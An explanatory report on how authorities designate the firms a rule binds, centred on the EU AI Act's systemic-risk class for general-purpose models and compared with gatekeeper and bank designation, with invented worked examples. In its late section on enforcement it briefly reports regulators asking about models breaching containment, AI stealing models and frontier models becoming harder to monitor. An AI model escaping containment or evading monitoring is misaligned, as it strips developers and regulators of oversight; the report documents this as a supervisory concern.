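# How regulators name the firms a rule binds: designation of frontier AI developers and its precedents in digital markets and finance

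## What it means to designate a firm, and how a list differs from a threshold

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often want their strictest rules to apply to frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable models. A statute can describe these companies in general terms and leave each company to check whether it fits the description, or an authority can name them, which is called designation. Financial regulators had been designating banks for more than a decade before the European Union put a version of designation into its 2024 AI Act.

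"Frontier" has no settled legal meaning. The US government's 2023 Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation models", the AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the leading laboratories tend to say "frontier models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these phrases are not synonyms. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguished two possible meanings. One is the set of models at the cutting edge, which changes as the field advances. The other is any model above a certain level of danger, which after a few years would include models far behind the state of the art.

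Any definition of frontier AI needs a cut-off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead counted models trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run to date, and forecast a median of 14 to 16 of them, with a 90% range from 6 to 35. An authority could keep a list of that length, but it would still have to decide which firms near the cut-off to include.

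### Designation and its neighbours

A designation is a formal decision by an authority that a named firm, service or model is subject to a set of duties. A designation list is the published record of everything an authority has designated under one law.

The main alternative to designation is a self-executing definition, a statutory test that binds any firm that meets it, without a decision naming the firm. Most thresholds work this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to everyone above it. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer Federal Reserve supervision because of their size. The report calls these banks "designated", as people often do, but no official has to select them.

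A self-executing definition takes effect at once and covers even companies the regulator has never heard of. Its weakness is that the company itself usually decides whether the definition applies. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning. When companies alone make that decision, the result can be "null compliance", in which hardly anyone reports and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that don't report are breaking the rule. A company that an authority has named cannot decide for itself that it is out of scope, but the authority must first find the company, gather evidence about it and defend the decision to name it.

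Many laws combine lists and thresholds through a rebuttable presumption, which treats a firm or model as covered once it reaches the threshold, unless the firm proves otherwise. The threshold settles most cases, and officials spend their time on the ones that companies dispute.

Designation also differs from a licence, which is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A designated firm may continue its business under extra duties, and an undesignated firm needs no permission. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from a US advocacy group, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. As described, this is close to licensing without written conditions. A registry is milder than designation or licensing. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose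 a database to which developers would report their most capable models before deployment, and expressly exclude any licensing requirement.

Voluntary membership is different again, because the company chooses to join. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the EU's Code of Practice for such models as a voluntary tool, and a developer that declines to sign it still has all its duties under the AI Act. The AI self-regulatory organisation proposed in Lawfare sounds voluntary, but its rules would have the force of law under an agency's supervision and would bind every frontier developer, so somebody would still have to decide which companies are frontier developers.

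Six regimes show how differently authorities have gone about it:

- Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can place a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks and to be built into many products) in a stricter class for models with systemic risk.
- Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates as gatekeepers the companies whose platforms businesses rely on to reach users.
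- The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs.
- In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs, can vote to put a financial company other than a bank under Federal Reserve supervision.
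- The EU's financial supervisors designate the technology suppliers that banks and insurers could not easily do without.
- Several US states have passed frontier safety laws, and California's relies on a self-executing definition of the developers it covers.

### Decisions that create a duty and decisions that record one

Lists that look alike can have quite different legal effects. Under the DMA, the Commission's decision to designate a firm creates the firm's main obligations. Bostoen and Monti (2025), in *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act*, explain that the law applies to firms that operate one of ten kinds of platform service and have been designated as gatekeepers for it. A rival of the same size without a designation escapes the main obligations, which is why Bruegel's *The difficulty of designating gatekeepers under the EU Digital Markets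 Act* (2023) calls the designation step critical. The only earlier duty is to notify the Commission within two months of reaching the law's numerical thresholds.

Under the AI Act, some designation decisions record a status the model already had, and others create it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways into the systemic-risk class. A model enters if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties for a model with high-impact capabilities begin when it meets that condition, even if the developer does not notify the Commission and the Commission designates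 the model only later. The developer may also face a fine for failing to notify. When the Commission instead finds a model equivalent on the wider criteria, the duties begin on the day the developer learns of the decision. This is the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

A company missing from the gatekeeper list therefore has no gatekeeper obligations, but a developer whose model is missing from the AI Act's list may have been breaching the Act for months.

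### Five choices

Regulatory regimes differ in what they name. The AI Act covers models, while the DMA covers a company for a particular service, so a firm can be a gatekeeper for its browser but not its messaging app. Financial regulators name whole companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier AI statutes to do the same and cover large developers rather than particular models. *The California Report* raises concerns about generic company measures such as headcount. Small firms can build very influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a test of company size would cover giants from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. That objection is more about how to measure companies than whether to name them, since a law could name companies but select them by the models they train.

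*The California Report* sorts possible criteria into properties of the developer (number of employees), of cost (training computation), of the model (scores on tests for dangerous abilities) and of impact (number of users). Measures closer to actual harm tend to become available later. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but test results require a finished model, and the number of users is known only after release. An outsider may be able to rerun a test, while checking a computation figure can require access to records of the machines. The report concludes that computation works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. A criterion can also be absolute or relative. The Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises with the most advanced models, but the threshold for the presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it.

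A single executive body, such as the Commission, may decide which firms to designate, or a council may vote on it. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over any bank, so national regulators put its list into effect. With a self-executing definition, the legislature has in a sense already decided, for companies that may not have existed when it voted.

A designated firm needs a way to object, and the timing of the objection matters as much as the grounds. The firm may get a hearing before the decision, a chance to rebut a presumption, a later review or an appeal to a court. An objection has suspensive effect if the firm's duties pause while the authority or court considers it. This spares a wrongly designated firm from complying unnecessarily until it wins, but it also gives a correctly designated firm an incentive to object and prolong the process. Under the Commission's guidelines,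 a developer notifying a model can argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk class, but this argument does not have suspensive effect.

A list also needs procedures for adding and removing firms. An authority may designate a firm after the firm notifies it, or on its own initiative (ex officio designation). It may later reassess whether the designation should stand, either on a timetable or on request. The Commission must review gatekeepers at least every three years, according to Bostoen and Monti. Under the AI Act, the developer has to request reassessment. For models designated on the wider criteria, at least six months must have passed and the reasons must be new, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Relative criteria complicate removal. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a model can drop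 out of the AI Act's stricter class because newer models have overtaken it, even though its own risks and uses have not changed.

### Two ways to get the list wrong

An authority can err by naming a firm that does not pose the risk (wrongful inclusion) or by failing to name one that does (wrongful omission). Bostoen and Monti, writing about the DMA, call these errors false positives and false negatives. They match false positives with a rebuttal procedure and false negatives with a power to designate on qualitative grounds, regardless of a firm's numbers.

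Suppose a law is meant to cover developers whose models could help an amateur break into a power grid, and it presumes that anyone who uses more than 100 units of computation to train a model is such a developer. Of the four companies in this example, Birch has a large model that only forecasts the weather, and Cedar used little computation to train a capable model on the outputs of a stronger one.

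| Developer | Computation | Poses the risk? | Number alone | Add rebuttal | Add discretionary power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 300 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 150 | No | Covered (wrong) | Free | Free |
| Cedar | 60 | Yes | Free (wrong) | Free (wrong) | Covered |
| Dogwood | 20 | No | Free | Free | Free |

No single threshold gets all four right, because any threshold low enough to catch Cedar also catches Birch. A regulator can exempt Birch through rebuttal and use its discretionary power to include Cedar. The Commission has done both under the DMA. It left out Google's Gmail, which had enough users to qualify, and added Apple's tablet operating system, which did not meet the thresholds.

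The table assumes that the authority judges every case correctly. In practice Alder can file a rebuttal too, and if officials believe it, the procedure that exempted Birch produces a wrongful omission. An authority with discretion can also wrongly designate Dogwood. Birch knows its own model, bears the burden of being wrongly included and will hire lawyers to contest it. Cedar has no reason to report itself, and the people at risk from its model may never have heard of it. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore hear far more about wrongful inclusion than about wrongful omission.

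A discretionary power also applies only within the scope of the law that grants it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, meets many of the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk. But only general-purpose models can be placed in that stricter class, and the Act is ambiguous about whether a biological model counts as one. If it does not, the Commission cannot designate ESM3, however dangerous the model might be.

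### Two meanings of systemic risk

Finance and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but the similarity is partly misleading. In finance, it means the risk that distress at one firm spreads to others until the financial system stops working. For example, a bank may fail and be unable to repay its lenders, or it may sell assets in a hurry and lower the price of what other banks hold, and some of those banks then fail too. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. On this view, a bank is systemic because of its size and its connections.

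The AI Act defines systemic risk by what a model can do. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. This spread resembles contagion, but it doesn't require any other AI company to get into trouble. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would fit the definition even if every other developer were unaffected.

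Hacker and colleagues think the Act is wrong to treat systemic risk as a property of certain models. Research on systemic risk in finance looks at interactions between firms, they argue, and an older or smaller model can do widespread damage if enough institutions depend on it. They accept that a legislature may reserve its heaviest duties for certain models, for instance to spare small companies, but they object that the Act presents this policy choice as if it were a fact about where the risk lies.

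Another dispute is whether safeguards affect a model's classification. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues favour, a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk and so fall outside the class. The Commission rejects that argument in its guidelines, which say that safeguards help a developer meet its duties but do not remove them. Bank regulation is a poor guide here because a bank's balance sheet and its debts to other banks are already on record, whereas evidence of what a new model can do comes largely from tests, which the developer is usually the first to run.

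## Designating an AI model under the EU AI Act

A developer whose model enters the AI Act's systemic-risk class takes on duties that developers of other general-purpose models do not have. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models also lose their exemption from some documentation duties once their model is in the class. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a breach.

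Articles 51 and 52 govern which models enter the class. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left both articles unchanged, judging by the European Commission's consolidated text. Much of the procedural detail comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, on which it has said it will base its enforcement. The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025 and to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

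### Entering the class by computation

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These must be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The Commission is supposed to specify these in delegated acts, which are rules the statute empowers it to adopt. It had not done so when it published its guidelines, so classification depended mainly on the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

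The legislature explains its reasons in Recital 111 of the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*). Training computation was one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities when the Act came into force, and the full range of those capabilities may become clear only after release. Under the recital, the Commission should adjust the compute threshold over time and add benchmarks. Article 51(3) requires it to do so, but only "when necessary".

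Developers do the counting themselves. The European Commission offers two formulas in an annex to its guidelines. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the developer achieves on average. The other formula works for many large language models and needs only the model's size and the amount of training data:

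C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). A developer may use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 when the true figure is almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer later discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned. If a new model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, the developer may leave out the computation used to train the parent. Cedar, whose model learned from a stronger one, would therefore count the computation used to generate those outputs, if they were not public, but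 not the much larger amount used to train the stronger model.

Under Article 52(1), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met the condition or will meet it. Notification can therefore come before training has finished. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects developers to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the total, since any later work it does on the model counts as part of the same model and can push the total over the threshold. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

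The European Commission's guidelines interpret the duty to notify more narrowly than the text of the Act suggests. Article 52(1) attaches the duty to high-impact capabilities, and computation is only a way of presuming them. Read literally, it would require a developer to notify if its model matched the best models with 6 × 10^24 operations. But until a delegated act adds other tests, the Commission recognises only two triggers: passing 10^25 operations, and making a large modification (one using more than about a third of the original model's training computation) to someone else's model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer that used 6 × 10^24 operations therefore does not have to tell the Commission that its model exists, even though the model meets the condition in Article 51, which places it in the class and makes the extra duties apply.

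### Arguing that a model does not belong

A developer whose model passes the threshold can include an objection in its notification. Under Article 52(2), it must show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer and will assess whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. The Digital Markets Act uses the same test.

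The developer's most promising argument is that its model is not among the best. It should submit benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them, for example extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once. Officials will also consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a stronger case than the developer of one at 10^26.

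The level of high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so the date of the comparison matters. The Commission intends to assess whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If a developer notifies before training, the Commission would compare the model's forecast capabilities with those of the best models that exist at that time. Competitors may overtake the model before its release, but that would not help the developer's objection.

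A developer could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines leave this option open in principle but give no example of an argument that would succeed. They rule out the most obvious one, that the developer's safeguards have dealt with the risk.

If the Commission intends to reject an objection, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its response. The developer also has a right to see the file, subject to the protection of other parties' business secrets, and the final decision must give reasons. These protections come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and general principles of EU law. Article 52 itself contains almost no procedural rules and sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

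The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules for evaluating models and for imposing fines under the Act, but it does not cover decisions on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and detailed rules govern how the developer's lawyers and technical experts may see confidential documents. The regulation also requires the Commission to take account of the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, but a developer that receives a draft rejection has no guaranteed number of days to reply.

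The lack of a deadline for the Commission's decision matters more because an objection does not suspend the developer's obligations. Even if the Commission accepts the objection, the obligations end only on the day the developer learns of the decision, so a developer that was right from the start must still comply until then.

Acceptance of an objection is also conditional. The European Commission will require the developer to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or the information proves seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. It may then reverse the decision. This is a sensible precaution when much of the evidence consists of forecasts about an unfinished model. Even if nothing changes, an accepted objection only rebuts the presumption, and the Commission can still designate the same model on wider criteria.

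### Designation on the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can find a model equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities, either ex officio or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. In either case it must take account of seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces from the Act:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
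- (c) the computation used for training, in floating-point operations or as indicated by other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
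- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights and does not require a model to meet a set number of them. Recital 111 refers to an "overall assessment". The first three criteria describe what went into a model, and they would often lead to the same result as the computation threshold. Criterion (e) is probably the most useful for a capable model trained with little computation. Criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the legislature had models like ESM3 at least partly in mind, provided they count as general-purpose.

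Unlike passing the 10^25 threshold, passing 10,000 business users establishes only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still weigh the rest and decide whether to designate the model. The developer does not have to notify anyone on reaching 10,000. The criteria set no figure for end-users, so a chatbot with a hundred million private users and few business customers gets no presumption of reach.

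The Act does not clearly settle whether the Commission could designate a popular model of middling ability. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 treats significant market impact due to reach as a separate reason to consider a model systemic. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could argue that reach makes an existing risk larger but cannot make up for missing capabilities. The wording of Article 51 seems to favour the Commission, since "or an impact" would add little if every designated model also needed frontier abilities. A developer's lawyers would still look for this weak point. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an external study on the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

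The Commission can rewrite the annex by delegated act and can also change the computation threshold, so it has a good deal of control over the tests it applies.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel is the Act's main safeguard against the Commission overlooking a model. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires them to be independent of AI developers and lets them prepare an alert on their own initiative, but sending it takes at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes. With the support of a third of the panel, members can ask the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, to obtain documents from a developer, but the Office can refuse.

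The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. Point (a) covers a model that the panel suspects of posing a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Point (b) covers a model that it suspects of meeting the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk class. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert under point (a), although one would expect it to refer to point (b).

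This may be a drafting slip, and the guidelines repeat the reference without comment. But the reference makes sense on one reading. One of the two conditions in Article 51 is a Commission decision, and the panel can hardly suspect that a model meets that condition before the Commission has decided. An alert under point (b) would then concern the other condition, high-impact capabilities, and typically a model whose developer should have notified the Commission but did not. The Commission can designate those models separately under Article 52(1). Point (a) would be for models that cause concern for some other reason, which is what Annex XIII is for.

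The ground the panel cites matters little in practice. If it sends an alert on the "wrong" ground, the Commission can read the evidence and designate the model ex officio. The mismatch would mainly give a developer an argument against a decision that relied on the alert alone.

An alert leads to designation less directly than Article 52 suggests. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, and can ask for more information. It then either closes the alert or uses its investigative and corrective powers. These let it request information, evaluate the model, or ask the developer for measures ranging from extra safeguards to withdrawal from the market. Before using these powers, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. Designation is not an option at this stage, and the Commission would have to decide on it separately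 under Article 52, with no deadline.

### Contesting a designation, and failing to notify

A developer whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria cannot use the objection procedure, which is part of the notification process. It can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) six months after the designation, based on reasons that have arisen since that decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

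A developer can use a reassessment to show that its model or the model's circumstances have changed. To dispute the facts behind the original designation, it must make its case before the decision, under the general right to be heard, or afterwards in the EU's courts.

When the Commission designates a model because the developer failed to give notice of it, the decision comes under Article 52(1) instead. The table compares this with the other routes to designation.

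| How the model entered the class | When the duties begin | How the developer can contest it under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| It passed 10^25 and the developer notified | When it passes the threshold | Arguments filed with the notification |
| It passed 10^25, the developer did not notify, and the Commission designated it | When it passed the threshold, however late the decision | No procedure after the decision |
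| The Commission designated it on the Annex XIII criteria | When the developer learns of the decision | Request for reassessment after six months, for new reasons |

The empty place in the table follows from the wording of Article 52. Developers submit objections with their notification, and they can request reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under Article 52(4), which uses the Annex XIII criteria. A developer that does not notify therefore risks a fine and gives up its best opportunity to argue that its model does not belong in the class. A developer that does notify can also be left without a remedy. If the Commission rejects its objection and the model is far behind the frontier two years later, Article 52 gives the developer no way to request the model's removal from the class, whereas the developer of a model designated under Article 52(4) could ask every six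 months.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The list should include both designated models and those that entered through the presumption, without any decision naming them. The Act sets no publication date and makes the list subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. Since developers have to notify the Commission before training ends, it will learn about models they have not announced, and a developer could reasonably argue that listing one would reveal a commercial secret.

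### One model through both routes

Suppose that Elm, an invented company, settles its plans for a language model on Monday 1 February 2027. The model will have 200 billion parameters and learn from 10 trillion tokens. By the second formula, training will take about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The hardware formula gives the same result for about 2,340 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed for 120 days.

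Elm now knows that the model will pass the threshold. According to the European Commission's 2026 regulation, time limits under the AI Act run from the next working day, so the two weeks begin on Tuesday 2 February and Elm must notify by Monday 15 February. It does so, and attaches forecasts showing that the model will be well behind the best available.

Training begins on 1 March at a steady 10^23 operations a day. The model passes 10^25 operations on 9 June, nearly three weeks before the run ends, and the extra duties apply from that day unless the Commission has already accepted Elm's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments on 30 August, Elm will have had to comply for 82 days with duties that turned out not to fit its model. If the Commission rejects them that day and Elm waited for the answer before complying, Elm will have been in breach for 82 days.

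Suppose the Commission accepts the objection. Elm releases the model in October, and by January 2028 it has 14,000 registered business users in the EU, many of them hospitals. Elm probably does not have to notify again, because the Commission accepted the objection on the basis of the model's limited abilities, and those have not changed. It would have to if further training had brought the model close to the frontier. The panel then learns that attackers can use the model to alter patient records in several countries. On Monday 7 February, 31 of its 60 members vote to send an alert about a concrete risk, and the AI Office has until 21 February to decide what to do about it. The AI Office asks Elm for information.

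The Commission studies the reply, weighs the model's reach and access to hospital systems against its modest test scores, and sends Elm a draft decision. On 1 June 2028 it informs Elm that it has designated the model. The duties apply from that day, not from the date of the alert or the date the model passed 10,000 business users. Elm can request a reassessment from December. It would need a new reason, such as most of the hospitals having moved to another supplier, and could not argue again that its model was never capable enough to be in the class.

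If Elm had instead not notified the Commission in February 2027, and the Commission had discovered the model on its own, a decision on 1 June 2028 to designate the model for failure to notify would confirm that Elm's duties began on 9 June 2027. Elm might by then have been in breach for almost a year, and the Commission would never have received the forecasts that might have kept the model out of the class.

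## Whether the EU's criteria still pick out the frontier

Elm is an invented company because no real case is public. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires, and there was no public sign that it had designated any model by decision.

The class can have members that the European Commission has not announced, because a model enters it once its training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission says in an FAQ on its enforcement powers that developers of the most advanced models have had to notify it since August 2025, and that the AI Office has been receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission therefore probably knows which models most of the leading developers place in the class, but the public does not.

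Outsiders know even less about developers' objections. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish a developer's arguments or its own reply, so a developer could have argued that its model does not belong in the class, successfully or not, without the public knowing. There is also no publicly known alert from the scientific panel.

On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. Because there is no list, a hospital that builds software on one of these models has no official record of whether the developer owes the stricter duties.

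### The first information requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August, when the AI Office sent developers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the request from the recipients' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties under Article 55.

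Press accounts of the EU's information requests differ. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients along with more than 30 other companies, and said the requests focused on systemic risk.

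The most reliable account is probably Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, because it rests on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. It describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies, which had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the "most advanced" models received requests about safety and security, but Virkkunen did not say how many or which ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among them. The figure of 30 therefore cannot be used to estimate the size of the systemic-risk class.

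In the safety requests, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen explained that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A leaked list of recipients would therefore be a poor substitute for the missing designation list, because it could omit developers that clearly belong to the class.

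The AI Office seems to be working from an internal list of the developers in the class, since it had to decide who should get the Article 55 questions. That may be enough for supervision, because the duties do not depend on the list being published. But a developer that the Office has wrongly left out has little reason to correct the mistake, and nobody else can see it.

By November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises press reports that the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The same issue describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's heaviest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they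 want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Their complaint applies directly to classification, because the Commission needs a way to check whether a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations actually used twice that many.

The scientific panel could help, but it is new. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, so no panel existed to send an alert during the first ten months of the designation power. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still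 working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

So far the panel has helped the Commission question two companies that everyone already regards as frontier developers. It would contribute more to designation by finding a model that nobody had reported.

### How many models pass 10^25

When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the computation used to train published models, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, from 12 developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (a 90% range), with the number added growing each year.

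These counts cover models worldwide, including some that their developers may never offer in the EU. They are also cumulative, so a model withdrawn in 2026 would still be in the 2028 total. And they depend on estimates, because many developers do not publish their training computation. But none of these problems is large enough to account for a rise from two models to a hundred or more in five years.

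The rise follows from comparing a growing quantity with a fixed number. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used for the largest training runs grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Suppose that the largest run uses 2 × 10^25 operations when a legislature sets its threshold at 10^25, and that the largest runs then quadruple every year. Three years later the largest run will use

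2 × 10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

The EU's threshold began at half the size of the largest training run and is now less than 1% of it. Under the relative rule in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which sets the cut-off at a tenth of the largest run, the cut-off would now be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the EU's figure. Because the relative cut-off rises with the largest run, the paper forecasts that the number of models above it will stay roughly level, while the number above the fixed threshold will keep growing.

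Reaching 10^25 has also become affordable for companies that nobody would call frontier developers. Elm's training run used about 2,340 chips for 120 days, or 6.7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $13.5 million, which a medium-sized software company could pay.

Critics of the threshold can therefore argue that the presumption catches too many models by the Act's own standard. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. A model trained with 1% of the computation used in the largest training run is unlikely to be among the most advanced. The presumption still covers it, and if its developer objects, officials have to spend time on the objection that they could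 spend examining more dangerous models.

The first of two good replies is that a count of models overstates the number of companies affected. Epoch AI's 30 models came from 12 developers, and a large developer can reuse much of its security and testing across its models. In 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page still described the stricter class as relevant to a "small number of providers". This reply will weaken if newcomers like Elm account for more of the growth.

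The other reply builds on Hacker and colleagues' point about removal, that a model does not become less dangerous when newer ones overtake it. A fixed threshold keeps such models in the class. This is a strong argument for defining the class by an absolute level of danger, but a weaker defence of the present threshold. The legislature chose a relative definition, and a developer is entitled to rely on it when objecting.

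The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act. That would release Elm and most companies like it, but the threshold already misses some capable models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A model can also become more capable after training if its developer gives it better tools or lets it work on a problem for longer, and neither adds to its training total. Companies like Cedar, with capable models and modest training runs, were already below 10^25, and a higher threshold would leave more of them outside the presumption.

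A computation threshold therefore cannot fix both errors. The higher the Commission sets it, the more it will need its power to designate models on the wider criteria in Annex XIII.

### Criteria other than computation

In guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it, though the Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. Autonomy and access to tools are both part of criterion (e), and the guidance suggests that officials might let them outweigh a small training run or a modest number of users. This approach could cover a model that needed little computation to train but can operate a computer network for hours without help.

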